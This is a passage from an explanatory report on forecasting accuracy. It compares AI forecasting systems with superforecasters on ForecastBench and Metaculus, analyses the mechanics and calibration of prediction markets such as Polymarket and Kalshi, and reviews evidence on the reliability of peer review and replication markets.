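Discrimination rose much less, from 0.725 to 0.751 in the best case. The trained copies also gave low probabilities far more often than the original. They probably learned in part that most events in news questions don't happen, since only about 28% did. Similarly, people who received scores in the human experiments mostly learned to lower their confidence overall. A simple correction after the forecast might achieve much of the same effect. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for a comparison of the two approaches with equal data and computing power.

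Later systems can look for information, which gives them another way to improve. In *AlphaBet* (2026), agents (models that can use tools such as a search engine) forecast the same question on several dates, so the score can reward finding relevant news as well as judging it. *FutureWorld* (2026) generates about 2,000 new questions a day and updates the model as they resolve.

### Leakage and ForecastBench

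Testing a model on past questions, known as backtesting, is quick but unreliable. The outcome may be in the model's training data, or a search tool may return an article that was written after the event or has the wrong date. The choice of questions can also leak the answer. If a researcher in 2026 collects resolved questions of the form "Will this happen before 2030?", nearly all will have resolved yes, because questions about events that haven't happened are still open.

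Turtel and colleagues (2025) took precautions against each problem. They tested only on forecast dates after the last training question had resolved, kept only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed, and had another model flag news that should not have been available. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) used only questions dated after the release of the model it trained. These steps reduce leakage, but nobody can be sure they catch all of it.

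ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, avoids the problem by asking about events that have not happened yet, so, as Epoch AI notes, no model can have learned the outcomes in training. The benchmark issues 500 questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction platforms, and a program generates the rest from data such as share prices and economic statistics. The disadvantage is that a new system joins the main leaderboard only after 50 days, and questions about distant events take much longer to count.

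### Parity with superforecasters

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier ForecastBench update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found that superforecasters were more accurate than the best model, GPT-4.5. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the leading system, built by Cassi AI, was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms.

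Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two forecasters are equal, and this comparison has little human data. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their platform questions had resolved by August 2026. The systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

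Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Good Judgment Project's experiments support its point about teamwork. *Not So Fast* also objects that many platform questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, depend on data that machines can easily look up.

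The most serious objection is that the systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, calculated how well copying would score on a scale where always saying 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100.

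| Forecasts on platform questions | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, copied | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Most systems would have scored better by copying the market price. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's lead over the market looks significant if tested alone. Dominus considers it fair to test Cassi alone because the institute had singled it out beforehand, but the institute did so because Cassi was at the top of the leaderboard, a position that luck can help a system reach. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, had a significant lead over the market only when tested alone.

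Metaculus, a forecasting platform, provides a better comparison, because its professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the bots and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. In spring 2026 they trailed by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts the summer gap at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from zero. The professionals no longer have the "large margin" in these contests that Good Judgment's July article cited as evidence against parity. The best professionals may still be ahead individually, since four of the ten beat every bot in the summer.

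### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, for the first time. The Hindustan Times reports that AIs also finished second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimated he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning in a July forecast.

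The win is weaker evidence than the team comparison. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who wins. The entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and total points reward diligence as well as judgment. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a simple bot that came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup. It also came 33rd among the 54 participants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, so nearly everyone it beat had answered a smaller share. The questions all resolve within about four months, so success is weak evidence of skill at forecasting years ahead.

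### Conditional questions

Decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they choose one policy rather than another. A November 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, based on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. This account is second-hand and gives no figures, and the systems tested were much older than those that reached parity. The institute was preparing a new benchmark that should give a better measure.

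### Why trading profits are weaker evidence

Some developers cite profits instead of scores. One of the founders of Preseen, a forecasting company, turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. But a trader can make money without being more accurate than the market. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 50 cents, and an overconfident model forecasts 95%. The model's expected Brier score is 0.36, much worse than the market's 0.25. Yet buying the contract earns an expected 10 cents, because the model correctly puts the chance above 50%.

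In the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, the trained model also had a clearly worse Brier score than Polymarket, but it made $52 on $433, a return of about 12%, in a simulation that bet on every test question. Almost all the profit came from questions the market priced between 40% and 60%.

Real traders can also skip questions on which they have no advantage, while a benchmark scores forecasters on every question. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* adds that bots can search hundreds of markets a week for small errors and act before people do, so their profits depend on speed and persistence as well as accuracy. The public hears mostly about the winners, and without a record of every forecast, an outsider can't tell whether a large profit came from skill, a few lucky bets at high stakes, or being the luckiest of many traders.

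## How do prediction markets hold forecasters to account?

Forecasters in a prediction market lose money for a bad forecast instead of getting a bad score. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens, someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to gain 20 cents by buying at 50 cents, and buying pushes the price up. People who think the event is less likely sell, which pushes the price down. Once the two sides balance, people read a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance.

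### From prices to probabilities

That reading is only approximate, because a price depends on how much money traders bet on their beliefs. Suppose ten traders stake $100 each, and seven of them believe an event has a 75% chance while three believe it has a 5% chance. At a price of 70 cents, the seven can buy 1,000 contracts that pay if the event happens. The three can buy 1,000 contracts that pay if it doesn't, at 30 cents each, so the market balances at 70% even though the traders' average belief is only 54%. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, cites a 2006 paper by Charles Manski for the general point that prices need not equal average beliefs.

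Weighting traders' forecasts by their money makes more sense once they have a history, because those who have been right have more to bet. Suppose two traders with $100 each give an event an 80% and a 60% chance, and both bet to maximize the long-run growth of their money. The price settles at 70%. If the event happens, the first trader ends up with $114 and the second with $86, so the first has 57% of the money and correspondingly more influence on the price of the next question. If it doesn't happen, the first ends up with $67 and the second with $133.

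Under this betting rule, each outcome multiplies a trader's money by the ratio of their probability for that outcome to the market's. The logarithm of their wealth therefore changes by their log score minus the market's. A market of such traders would weight each of them by their accumulated log score without anyone calculating it.

Real traders follow no such rule, but their earnings partly reflect accuracy. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) examined a Good Judgment Project market where traders also had to state their beliefs, and found a correlation of 0.55 between the accuracy of those beliefs and trading profits. Earnings rankings were less stable from season to season than Brier rankings, partly because one large bet can dominate a season's earnings. Traders also don't reliably learn from their losses. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction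 Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) found that buyers of unlikely outcomes on Polymarket lose money at every level of experience.

### Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule

On most exchanges, a trader needs somebody to take the other side of a bet. The economist Robin Hanson proposed replacing that person with a program that always offers to trade at a price set by a formula. Under his logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, the price of a contract that pays if the event happens is

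price = e^(y/b) ÷ (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here y is the number of "yes" contracts the program has sold, n is the number of "no" contracts, and b is a number chosen by the market's sponsor. A larger b means that each purchase moves the price less. The total that traders have paid so far is

b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)) − b × ln(2)

Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 50%. A trader who wants to move it to 70% must buy 84.7 "yes" contracts, because 100 × ln(0.7/0.3) is 84.7. The contracts cost $51.10 by the second formula. If the event happens, the contracts pay $84.70, so the trader gains $33.60. If it doesn't, the trader loses the $51.10.

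Both amounts are 100 times the change in the log score. Moving a forecast from 50% to 70% improves the log score by ln(0.7) − ln(0.5) = 0.336 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.511 if it doesn't. The trader is in effect betting that their forecast will score better than the previous one. Because the log score is proper, traders maximize their expected profit by moving the price to the probability they believe. The table shows the choices for someone who believes the probability is 70%.

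| Price after trading | Gain if the event happens | Loss if it does not | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $18.20 | $22.30 | $6.10 |
| 70% | $33.60 | $51.10 | $8.20 |
| 80% | $47.00 | $91.60 | $5.40 |

The next trader's bet starts from 70%, so the intermediate prices cancel when everyone's results are added together, leaving only the first and last. The sponsor, who subsidizes the market to get a forecast, therefore loses most if the final price is 100% and the event happens, or 0% and it doesn't. That loss is 100 × ln(2), or about $69.30, however many people trade.

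The guarantee of honesty assumes that each person trades only once. Someone who can trade again might push the price the wrong way, wait for others to follow, and then buy more cheaply. The guarantee also depends on the usual conditions for properness, such as indifference to risk.

### Markets against scored polls

A prediction poll is the natural alternative to a market. People state probabilities and receive Brier scores, and a formula combines their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned volunteers to one or the other. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) reports on more than 2,400 people and 261 events over two seasons. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* adds that the comparison left out superforecasters.

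Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But team polls were more accurate than the market when their forecasts were combined with a formula that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then adjusted the result for calibration. Pavel Atanasov, who led the study, wrote in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that polls reduced errors by 10% to 20%. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

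The experiment by Dana and colleagues shows how much the formula contributes. Its 535 traders had to state the probability of the event before placing each order, so the same people supplied both the prices and the beliefs. The study covered 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would carry out another nuclear test by a given date. Its Brier scores use the original scale, on which always forecasting 50% scores 0.5 rather than 0.25.

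| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Average of the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| The same, with more weight for better past forecasters | 0.217 |
| The same, moved away from 50% | 0.210 |
| Average of the last forecast and the market price | 0.210 |

The researchers had set the formula's parameters on an earlier year's data, so this is an out-of-sample test. Weighting people by their records lowered the score from 0.249 to 0.217, direct evidence that past scores can improve how forecasts are combined. Averages tend to be too cautious because each person knows only part of what the group knows, so the final step replaced the average p with p^a ÷ (p^a + (1 − p)^a). With a set to 2, this turns 70% into 84%.

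The full formula scored better than the market (0.210 against 0.227), but the difference could easily be luck (p = 0.15). Averaging the formula's forecasts with the market price improved on the price alone more consistently (p = 0.004), so the traders knew something that the price did not reflect.

Part of the market's trouble in these experiments came from its design. Traders could deal only with one another, so an order might go unfilled on a question that attracted few people. In the project's third season, about 1,300 people were randomly assigned to that kind of market or to one using Hanson's rule. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports Brier scores of 0.245 for the ordinary market and 0.211 for Hanson's, over 147 questions. The difference was largest soon after questions opened and on questions with few traders, where a program that always trades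 should help most.

The fourth season compared Hanson's market with team polls, each run once with ordinary forecasters and once with superforecasters. The polls used a similar formula that also weighted people by their activity and test results, and it gave the best forecaster 13 to 16 times the weight of a mid-ranked one.

| 136 questions | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
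| Hanson's market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll with the full formula | 0.203 | 0.156 |

The gap between markets and polls was too small to distinguish from chance. Using superforecasters instead of ordinary forecasters made about three times as much difference, even though the superforecaster groups had fewer than a third as many members. The whole gain came from better discrimination rather than better calibration. Most superforecasters chose their system or stayed in the one they knew, so their results are weaker evidence about markets versus polls than the ordinary forecasters' results. Moving the superforecasters' market prices away from 50%, by an amount estimated on the previous season, improved their score to 0.161 and removed most of the gap between their markets and polls.

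All of these markets used play money, and a few hundred people is a small crowd. Atanasov acknowledges that real money and thousands of traders might improve a market's performance. The US intelligence agencies also ran a market for their own analysts. Kokotajlo quotes a claim that the Good Judgment Project outperformed it by 25% or 30%, even though the analysts could read classified reports.

Where people already know the main facts, a market may predict little better than any other sensible method. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) found that the Las Vegas betting market predicted American football scores only 3% better than a simple statistical model and 1% better than a poll of fans. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that leagues deliberately make sport unpredictable by using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams.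 In the sports data, the market's Brier score was only 0.04 better than always saying 50%. On Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions, professional forecasters beat that baseline by 0.13, so knowledge can improve forecasts more there.

### How well calibrated are Polymarket and Kalshi?

Polymarket and its main US rival, Kalshi, now provide real-money data on a scale no experiment could match. Le used 353 million trades in about 429,000 contracts, up to the end of 2025. For each kind of event and each length of time before the contract closed, he looked for the slope, s, that best fits

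ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) = c + s × ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

where p is the price, q is how often the event happened, and c allows for a general tilt towards yes or no. A slope of 1 with no tilt means good calibration. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. The table converts some of Le's slopes for Kalshi into the chance that a 70-cent contract represents, leaving out the tilt.

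| | 3 to 6 hours before closing | More than a month before closing |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 75% | 81% |
| Sport | 68% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency | 71% | 76% |
| Finance | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 65% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 70% | 69% |

Prices are fairly reliable in most categories shortly before closing, but too cautious in nearly all of them when the outcome is more than a month away. Political prices are too cautious at almost every time horizon, and Le found the same on Polymarket. But Kalshi's political data cover only 6,609 contracts, and the effective sample is smaller still because many are on the same elections. Le also estimates that about half the variation among his slopes is noise.

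A single calibration curve for a whole exchange would hide these differences, because underconfidence in some forecasts can cancel overconfidence in others. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) makes this argument about temperature contracts, where pooling can mix errors about distant, unlikely temperatures with errors about near-term favourites.

The evidence least favorable to prediction markets comes from the 2024 US election. Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* covers more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges over the last five weeks of the campaign, with over $2 billion in trades. On the eve of the election, 93% of the markets on PredictIt, a smaller exchange, predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

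Those percentages don't measure calibration. If every favourite on a well-calibrated exchange cost 67 cents, only about 67% of them would win. The exchanges also listed different contracts, and a single surprise on election night could decide many of them together. Clinton and Huang's evidence of inefficiency is harder to dismiss. They found different prices for identical contracts on different exchanges, and opportunities to profit from the differences peaked in the last two weeks. If one exchange sells "yes" at 55 cents and another sells "no" on the same event at 40 cents, anyone can buy both for 95 cents and collect $1. Traders in an efficient market would quickly close that gap.

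Polymarket had the lowest share of correct predictions, but its prices were among the first to move. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) examined nine betting platforms during the same campaign and attributed nearly 85% of the price discovery to Polymarket and Betfair, a British exchange. New information seems to have reached prices there first, even though prices differed between exchanges.

### Known failures and what can fix them

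Gamblers have long overpaid for unlikely outcomes, a habit known as the favourite–longshot bias. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked for it in 588 million Polymarket trades between November 2022 and March 2026. On average, buyers lost 19 cents per dollar spent on contracts costing less than 10 cents, and gained just under 1 cent per dollar on contracts costing 90 cents or more. The estimate for long shots is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

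The result also depends on what counts as one observation. Bets on long shots lost 6% when every contract counted equally, but gained 4% when related contracts counted as a single event. The grouping matters because one election can have a separate contract for each of twenty candidates, and many of these are long shots that lose together. The bias was clear in politics and cryptocurrency, while in sport long shots made money.

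Even the 19% loss implies a small error in probability. A 5-cent contract that loses 19% on average pays out about 4% of the time, so its price overstates the probability by about one percentage point. That hardly matters to someone following an election, but someone estimating the chance of a disaster might spend a different amount on prevention at 4% than at 5%. A user with enough past data can correct the price with a slope like Le's.

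When few people trade, prices become outdated. In Dana and colleagues' experiment, prices did worse relative to stated beliefs when the gap between the best offers to buy and sell was wide. Hanson's rule fixes this at the sponsor's expense. Raising b from 100 to 1,000 increases the reward for research, because a trader who correctly moves the price from 50% to 70% earns $336 instead of $34. It also raises the sponsor's maximum loss to $693 per question. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in The Straits Times, reports that AI forecasting systems are spreading on both exchanges. These systems could make neglected markets cheaper to monitor.

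Reported trading volume can exaggerate how much attention a market gets. Some accounts trade mostly with a few partners, which may be a sign of sham trades meant to make a market look busy. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found this pattern in 17.7% of Polymarket accounts, though those accounts made only 3.9% of purchases by value.

Long contracts tie up money that could earn interest elsewhere. At 4% a year, a dollar in four years is worth about 85 cents today, so even somebody certain that an event will happen shouldn't pay more than 85 cents for the contract. Somebody certain that it won't happen shouldn't pay more than 85 cents for "no", so they won't push the "yes" price below 15 cents. This squeezes probabilities from 0% to 100% into prices from 15 to 85 cents, which would produce the excessive caution that Le found in distant contracts. An exchange can reduce this effect by paying interest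 on the money traders have at stake.

That explanation is incomplete, however. Losses on long shots on Polymarket were no smaller in events where traders can use the same cash to back several bets. In Dana and colleagues' data, prices in the first half of the time a question was open were worse than stated beliefs, mainly in discrimination. Pushing every price towards the middle wouldn't by itself cause that. The traders also had better information than their trades revealed.

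A person who wants to mislead the public can try to move a market's price by trading. In the example with b at 100, raising a candidate's price from 50% to 70% costs $51.10, with an expected loss of $8.70 if the true chance is 50%. Other traders can then profit by pushing the price back, so the manipulator has to keep paying to hold it up. Dana and colleagues argue that manipulation usually fails and can even make prices more accurate because it attracts informed traders, and they cite an experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) in support. This defence depends on informed traders having money to spare, so it is weakest in small markets that journalists quote but few people trade in.

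Manipulation is harder to identify in large markets, since outsiders can't observe a trader's motive. In October 2024, a French trader bet heavily on Donald Trump through Polymarket, where Trump's price peaked at 67% on 30 October. Tesvara's *The $3.6 Billion Bet*, a personal newsletter, reports that Polymarket attributed the bets to the trader's conviction, not manipulation. Polymarket had an interest in that conclusion, and Trump's victory doesn't settle the question, because a manipulator can also back a winner. Fortune (2026) reports a different worry among election officials, who fear that Americans will lose confidence in elections if they come to think that bettors influence the results.

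People disagree about insider trading because it usually makes the price more accurate, but at the expense of traders who lack the information. A civil servant who knows that a policy will be announced tomorrow will push the price towards 100%, and anyone who sees the price learns that the announcement is likely. But if other traders expect to lose to insiders, they'll stop trading, which leaves less money in the market to reward research. Insiders may also be able to delay or alter the event to suit their bets. An exchange can ban people who have control over an outcome and still let outsiders profit from research, but it may struggle to enforce the ban where traders use pseudonyms, as they do on Polymarket.

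Finally, a contract pays according to a ruling, which may not match what traders thought they were forecasting. Kalshi has offered a bet on whether the US government would confirm before September 2026 that aliens exist (Fortune, 2026). Its price depends partly on what counts as confirmation. If there is a 2% chance of a clear announcement and a further 3% chance that an ambiguous statement leads to a "yes", the contract is worth 5 cents. Precise criteria and a named source for the answer reduce this problem, though they suit some subjects better than others. In Le's data, 99.5% of Kalshi's weather contracts past their closing date had a definite outcome, compared with 94.1% of its political ones.

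### Markets on AI questions

Little of the money in prediction markets is bet on questions about technology. Asterisk (2026) estimates that sport makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, and that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up more than 80% of Polymarket's. In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data, Polymarket's technology category, which includes AI, attracted $260 million in purchases over more than three years, or 1.1% of the total. That averages about $60,000 per contract, compared with $225,000 in politics.

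It is not yet clear from these studies whether market prices on AI questions are well calibrated. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that the size of the long-shot bias in technology depends on how they weight purchases. Le put Polymarket's technology launches in a miscellaneous group and left that group out of his comparison. Over 90% of the money in the technology category was in contracts that had resolved by the end of March 2026, so most of the record covers questions that resolved within three or four years, and often much sooner.

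Short-term contracts are the easiest to settle, but their payouts may depend on something narrower than AI progress. For example, anyone can check which company's model leads a particular public leaderboard at the end of the month. If a company tunes a model to do well on that leaderboard, the price of its contract should rise, whether or not the model has become more useful. A contract on whether AI will reach human level by 2035 is closer to what people want to know, but its price would depend on who decides what human level means.

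If a prediction market pays no interest on stakes, people may be unable to trade on the most distant questions. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a sufficiently well-informed forecaster could come close to knowing whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. But if traders can earn 4% interest elsewhere, a dollar in 2050 is worth about 39 cents in 2026. Someone certain of "yes" and someone certain of "no" would together offer 78 cents for a pair of contracts that must cost $1, so they couldn't trade. At that rate, the limit is about 18 years for two people who are completely certain, and shorter for people with doubts.

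Insider trading is a particular risk with contracts on release dates and test results, because a few employees know the answer in advance and some of them decide it. A company could instead run a private market among those employees, but that creates a risk of leaks. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, said that this risk helped end one of the company's internal markets. Atanasov and colleagues recount that the questions Google most wanted probabilities for were so sensitive that it feared breaking securities rules on inside information. They suggest that a smaller, selected group of forecasters would leak less.

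## How does peer review compare with scoring and markets?

Peer reviewers check data, methods and argument, while a scoring rule uses only the forecast and the outcome, so the two catch different mistakes. Suppose an analyst forecasts that world output of a certain chip will double within three years, but her spreadsheet counts one factory twice. A reviewer who checks the spreadsheet can find the error within hours, but a score may never reveal it, because output might double anyway. Suppose another analyst argues carefully but is always too confident. Each of his reports may pass review because none contains a mistake a reviewer could point to, but scoring a hundred of his forecasts would reveal his overconfidence.

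In a market, a trader who notices the double-counted factory can bet against the first analyst's forecast, and one who knows the second analyst's record can bet against his. But the price wouldn't show the trader's reasons, so the first analyst couldn't learn from it which figure to correct.

Peer reviewers are rarely scored on their own judgments. They recommend acceptance or rejection, or rate quality, but don't give the probability of a defined event, so a journal can't calculate their Brier scores. Much of the research on peer review instead measures how far reviewers agree with one another. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of the evidence that found grant reviewers' judgments to be at best a weak guide to how well the research later performs. The review gave low agreement among reviewers as one of the main reasons.

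### How far do reviewers agree?

If two reviewers give opposite verdicts on whether a method is sound, at least one of them is wrong, so frequent disagreement limits how accurate reviewers can be. Reviewers who agree may share a mistake.

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34, which means that about a third of the variation in reviewers' ratings came from differences between manuscripts and the rest from disagreement. Studies with more manuscripts tended to find less agreement. Other studies used Cohen's kappa, which compares agreement with what chance would produce:

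kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The average kappa was 0.17. If two reviewers each accept half of all manuscripts, a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on about 59% of them, compared with 50% by chance.

Kappa can understate how well reviewers agree when most manuscripts get the same verdict. If two reviewers each recommend revision 90% of the time, they'll agree on 82% of manuscripts by chance, so even 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues for other statistics. Using one of them, it found that reviewers at a German journal agreed substantially about acceptance, though not about rejection. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among experts assessing applications to a European Union research programme, so low agreement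 isn't universal.

Adding reviewers makes their average more reliable. If a single review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has a reliability of

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that a single review had a reliability between 0.18 and 0.29. Applications typically had three to five reviewers, which raised the reliability of the average score to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers. Replacing a few eccentric reviewers wouldn't help much, because consistent differences between reviewers explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement. Choosing closer specialists wouldn't help much either, because they disagreed slightly more than general panel members did.

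Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They asked 43 reviewers to assess applications from a set of 25 and found no agreement about quality. An application's rating depended more on which reviewer received it than on the research it proposed.

NIH reviewers also meet to discuss applications, but discussion may only produce agreement within each panel. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels, no better than chance. A unanimous panel is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of reviewers who reached the same verdict separately.

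The NIH experiment probably exaggerates how little reviewers agree. As Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* points out, all the applications had eventually won funding, so they probably differed little in quality. A narrow range of quality lowers any reliability figure, even if reviewers can easily tell good work from bad. But the narrow range doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because 412 scientists who rated NIH proposals in a separate experiment also agreed little, and half of those proposals had failed to win funding.

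### The NeurIPS experiments

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested whether a second committee would make the same decisions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the first test, in 2014. The organisers randomly divided the reviewers into two groups and had both independently judge the same set of about 170 papers, out of 1,678 submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on a larger test in 2021. This time the committees didn't know about the experiment.

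| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Share on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

About half the accepted papers would have changed if the organisers had repeated the review process. That is better than chance, because random decisions at the 2021 acceptance rate would have changed 77% of them. The 2021 figures count as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Among the other 764 papers, the committees disagreed on 27%.

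Committees had the most trouble choosing the best work. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Grant reviewers showed a similar pattern in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, where pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time about whether weaker applications deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time about the top ones. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because when reviewers reject most applications, a second reviewer will often reject a weak one whatever its faults.

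Reviewers also disagree about the technical points that review is supposed to check. *Structured peer review* examined reviewers' answers to set questions about 107 manuscripts. The reviewers agreed at least partly in only 52% of cases on whether the statistics were appropriate and well described, and in 53% on whether the data supported the conclusions.

The 2021 NeurIPS organisers collected probabilities from authors rather than reviewers. Authors typically gave their own papers about a 70% chance of acceptance, but only about 26% were accepted. They were far more overconfident than forecasters in the Good Judgment Project. The gap doesn't show who was right about the papers' quality, because acceptance also depends on the committee. In about a third of cases, even co-authors disagreed on which of their joint papers was better.

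### Forecasting which findings will replicate

Comparing the accuracy of peer judgment and markets requires an outcome that everyone can observe, such as the result of a replication. In a replication, a team repeats a published experiment with new participants, usually more of them, and checks whether the effect appears again. Other researchers can forecast the result beforehand.

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) ran markets on whether 44 studies from three leading psychology journals would replicate. They gave psychologists $100 each to trade contracts that paid $1 if a study replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. (For one study that had originally found no effect, a second null result counted as success.) Before trading, the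 psychologists stated in a survey how likely they thought each replication was to succeed. By the time of publication, 41 replications had finished and 16 had succeeded. If a price above 50 cents counts as a forecast of success, the market was right about 29 of the 41. The average survey answer was right about 23 of 40.

Weighting the survey answers by people's self-rated knowledge of each subject made the results less accurate, with 20 of 40 right. By contrast, weighting by past scores improved the combined forecasts of the Good Judgment Project's traders.

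Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate 21 social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 replicated. A prediction market and a survey each correctly predicted 18 of the 21 results. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled this project with Dreber and colleagues' and two others, but left out one of Dreber and colleagues' 41 studies because it had no survey answers.

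| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average market price | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber and colleagues) | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology (Many Labs 2) | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% |
| *Nature* and *Science* (Camerer and colleagues) | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% |

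Researchers can therefore tell, to some extent, which published findings will hold up. The market's lead over the survey is less certain. The market was right about seven more findings out of 103, which could easily be luck (p = 0.29). Gordon and colleagues found a statistically clear lead when they measured the average distance between forecast and outcome, 0.384 against 0.423. But that measure is not a proper scoring rule. It favours extreme forecasts, and market prices were more extreme than survey averages. The averages, spreads and correlations they report imply that the market still leads slightly, with a Brier score of about 0.19 against 0.21 for the survey and 0.25 for always saying 50%.

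Both methods were too optimistic. The average market price implied that 63% of findings would replicate, but 49% did. Lowering every price by 14 points would have improved the market's Brier score to about 0.17, though nobody could have known the right correction in advance.

Traders' optimism made low prices more informative than high ones. Traders expected 31 findings to fail, and 28 did. They expected 72 to succeed, but only 47 did. Some of the failures may have occurred because the psychology and economics replication projects missed effects that were real but smaller than first reported.

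A more recent test had weaker results. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covered classic experiments on social psychology and decision-making, of which 16 replicated. Market prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes, compared with 0.58 in the pooled data, and survey answers had a correlation of 0.26. Both estimates are very uncertain because there were only 28 studies. The forecasters were again too optimistic. Their predicted replication rate was 70% in the market and 65% in the survey, but the actual rate was 57%.

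### Structured discussion against a market

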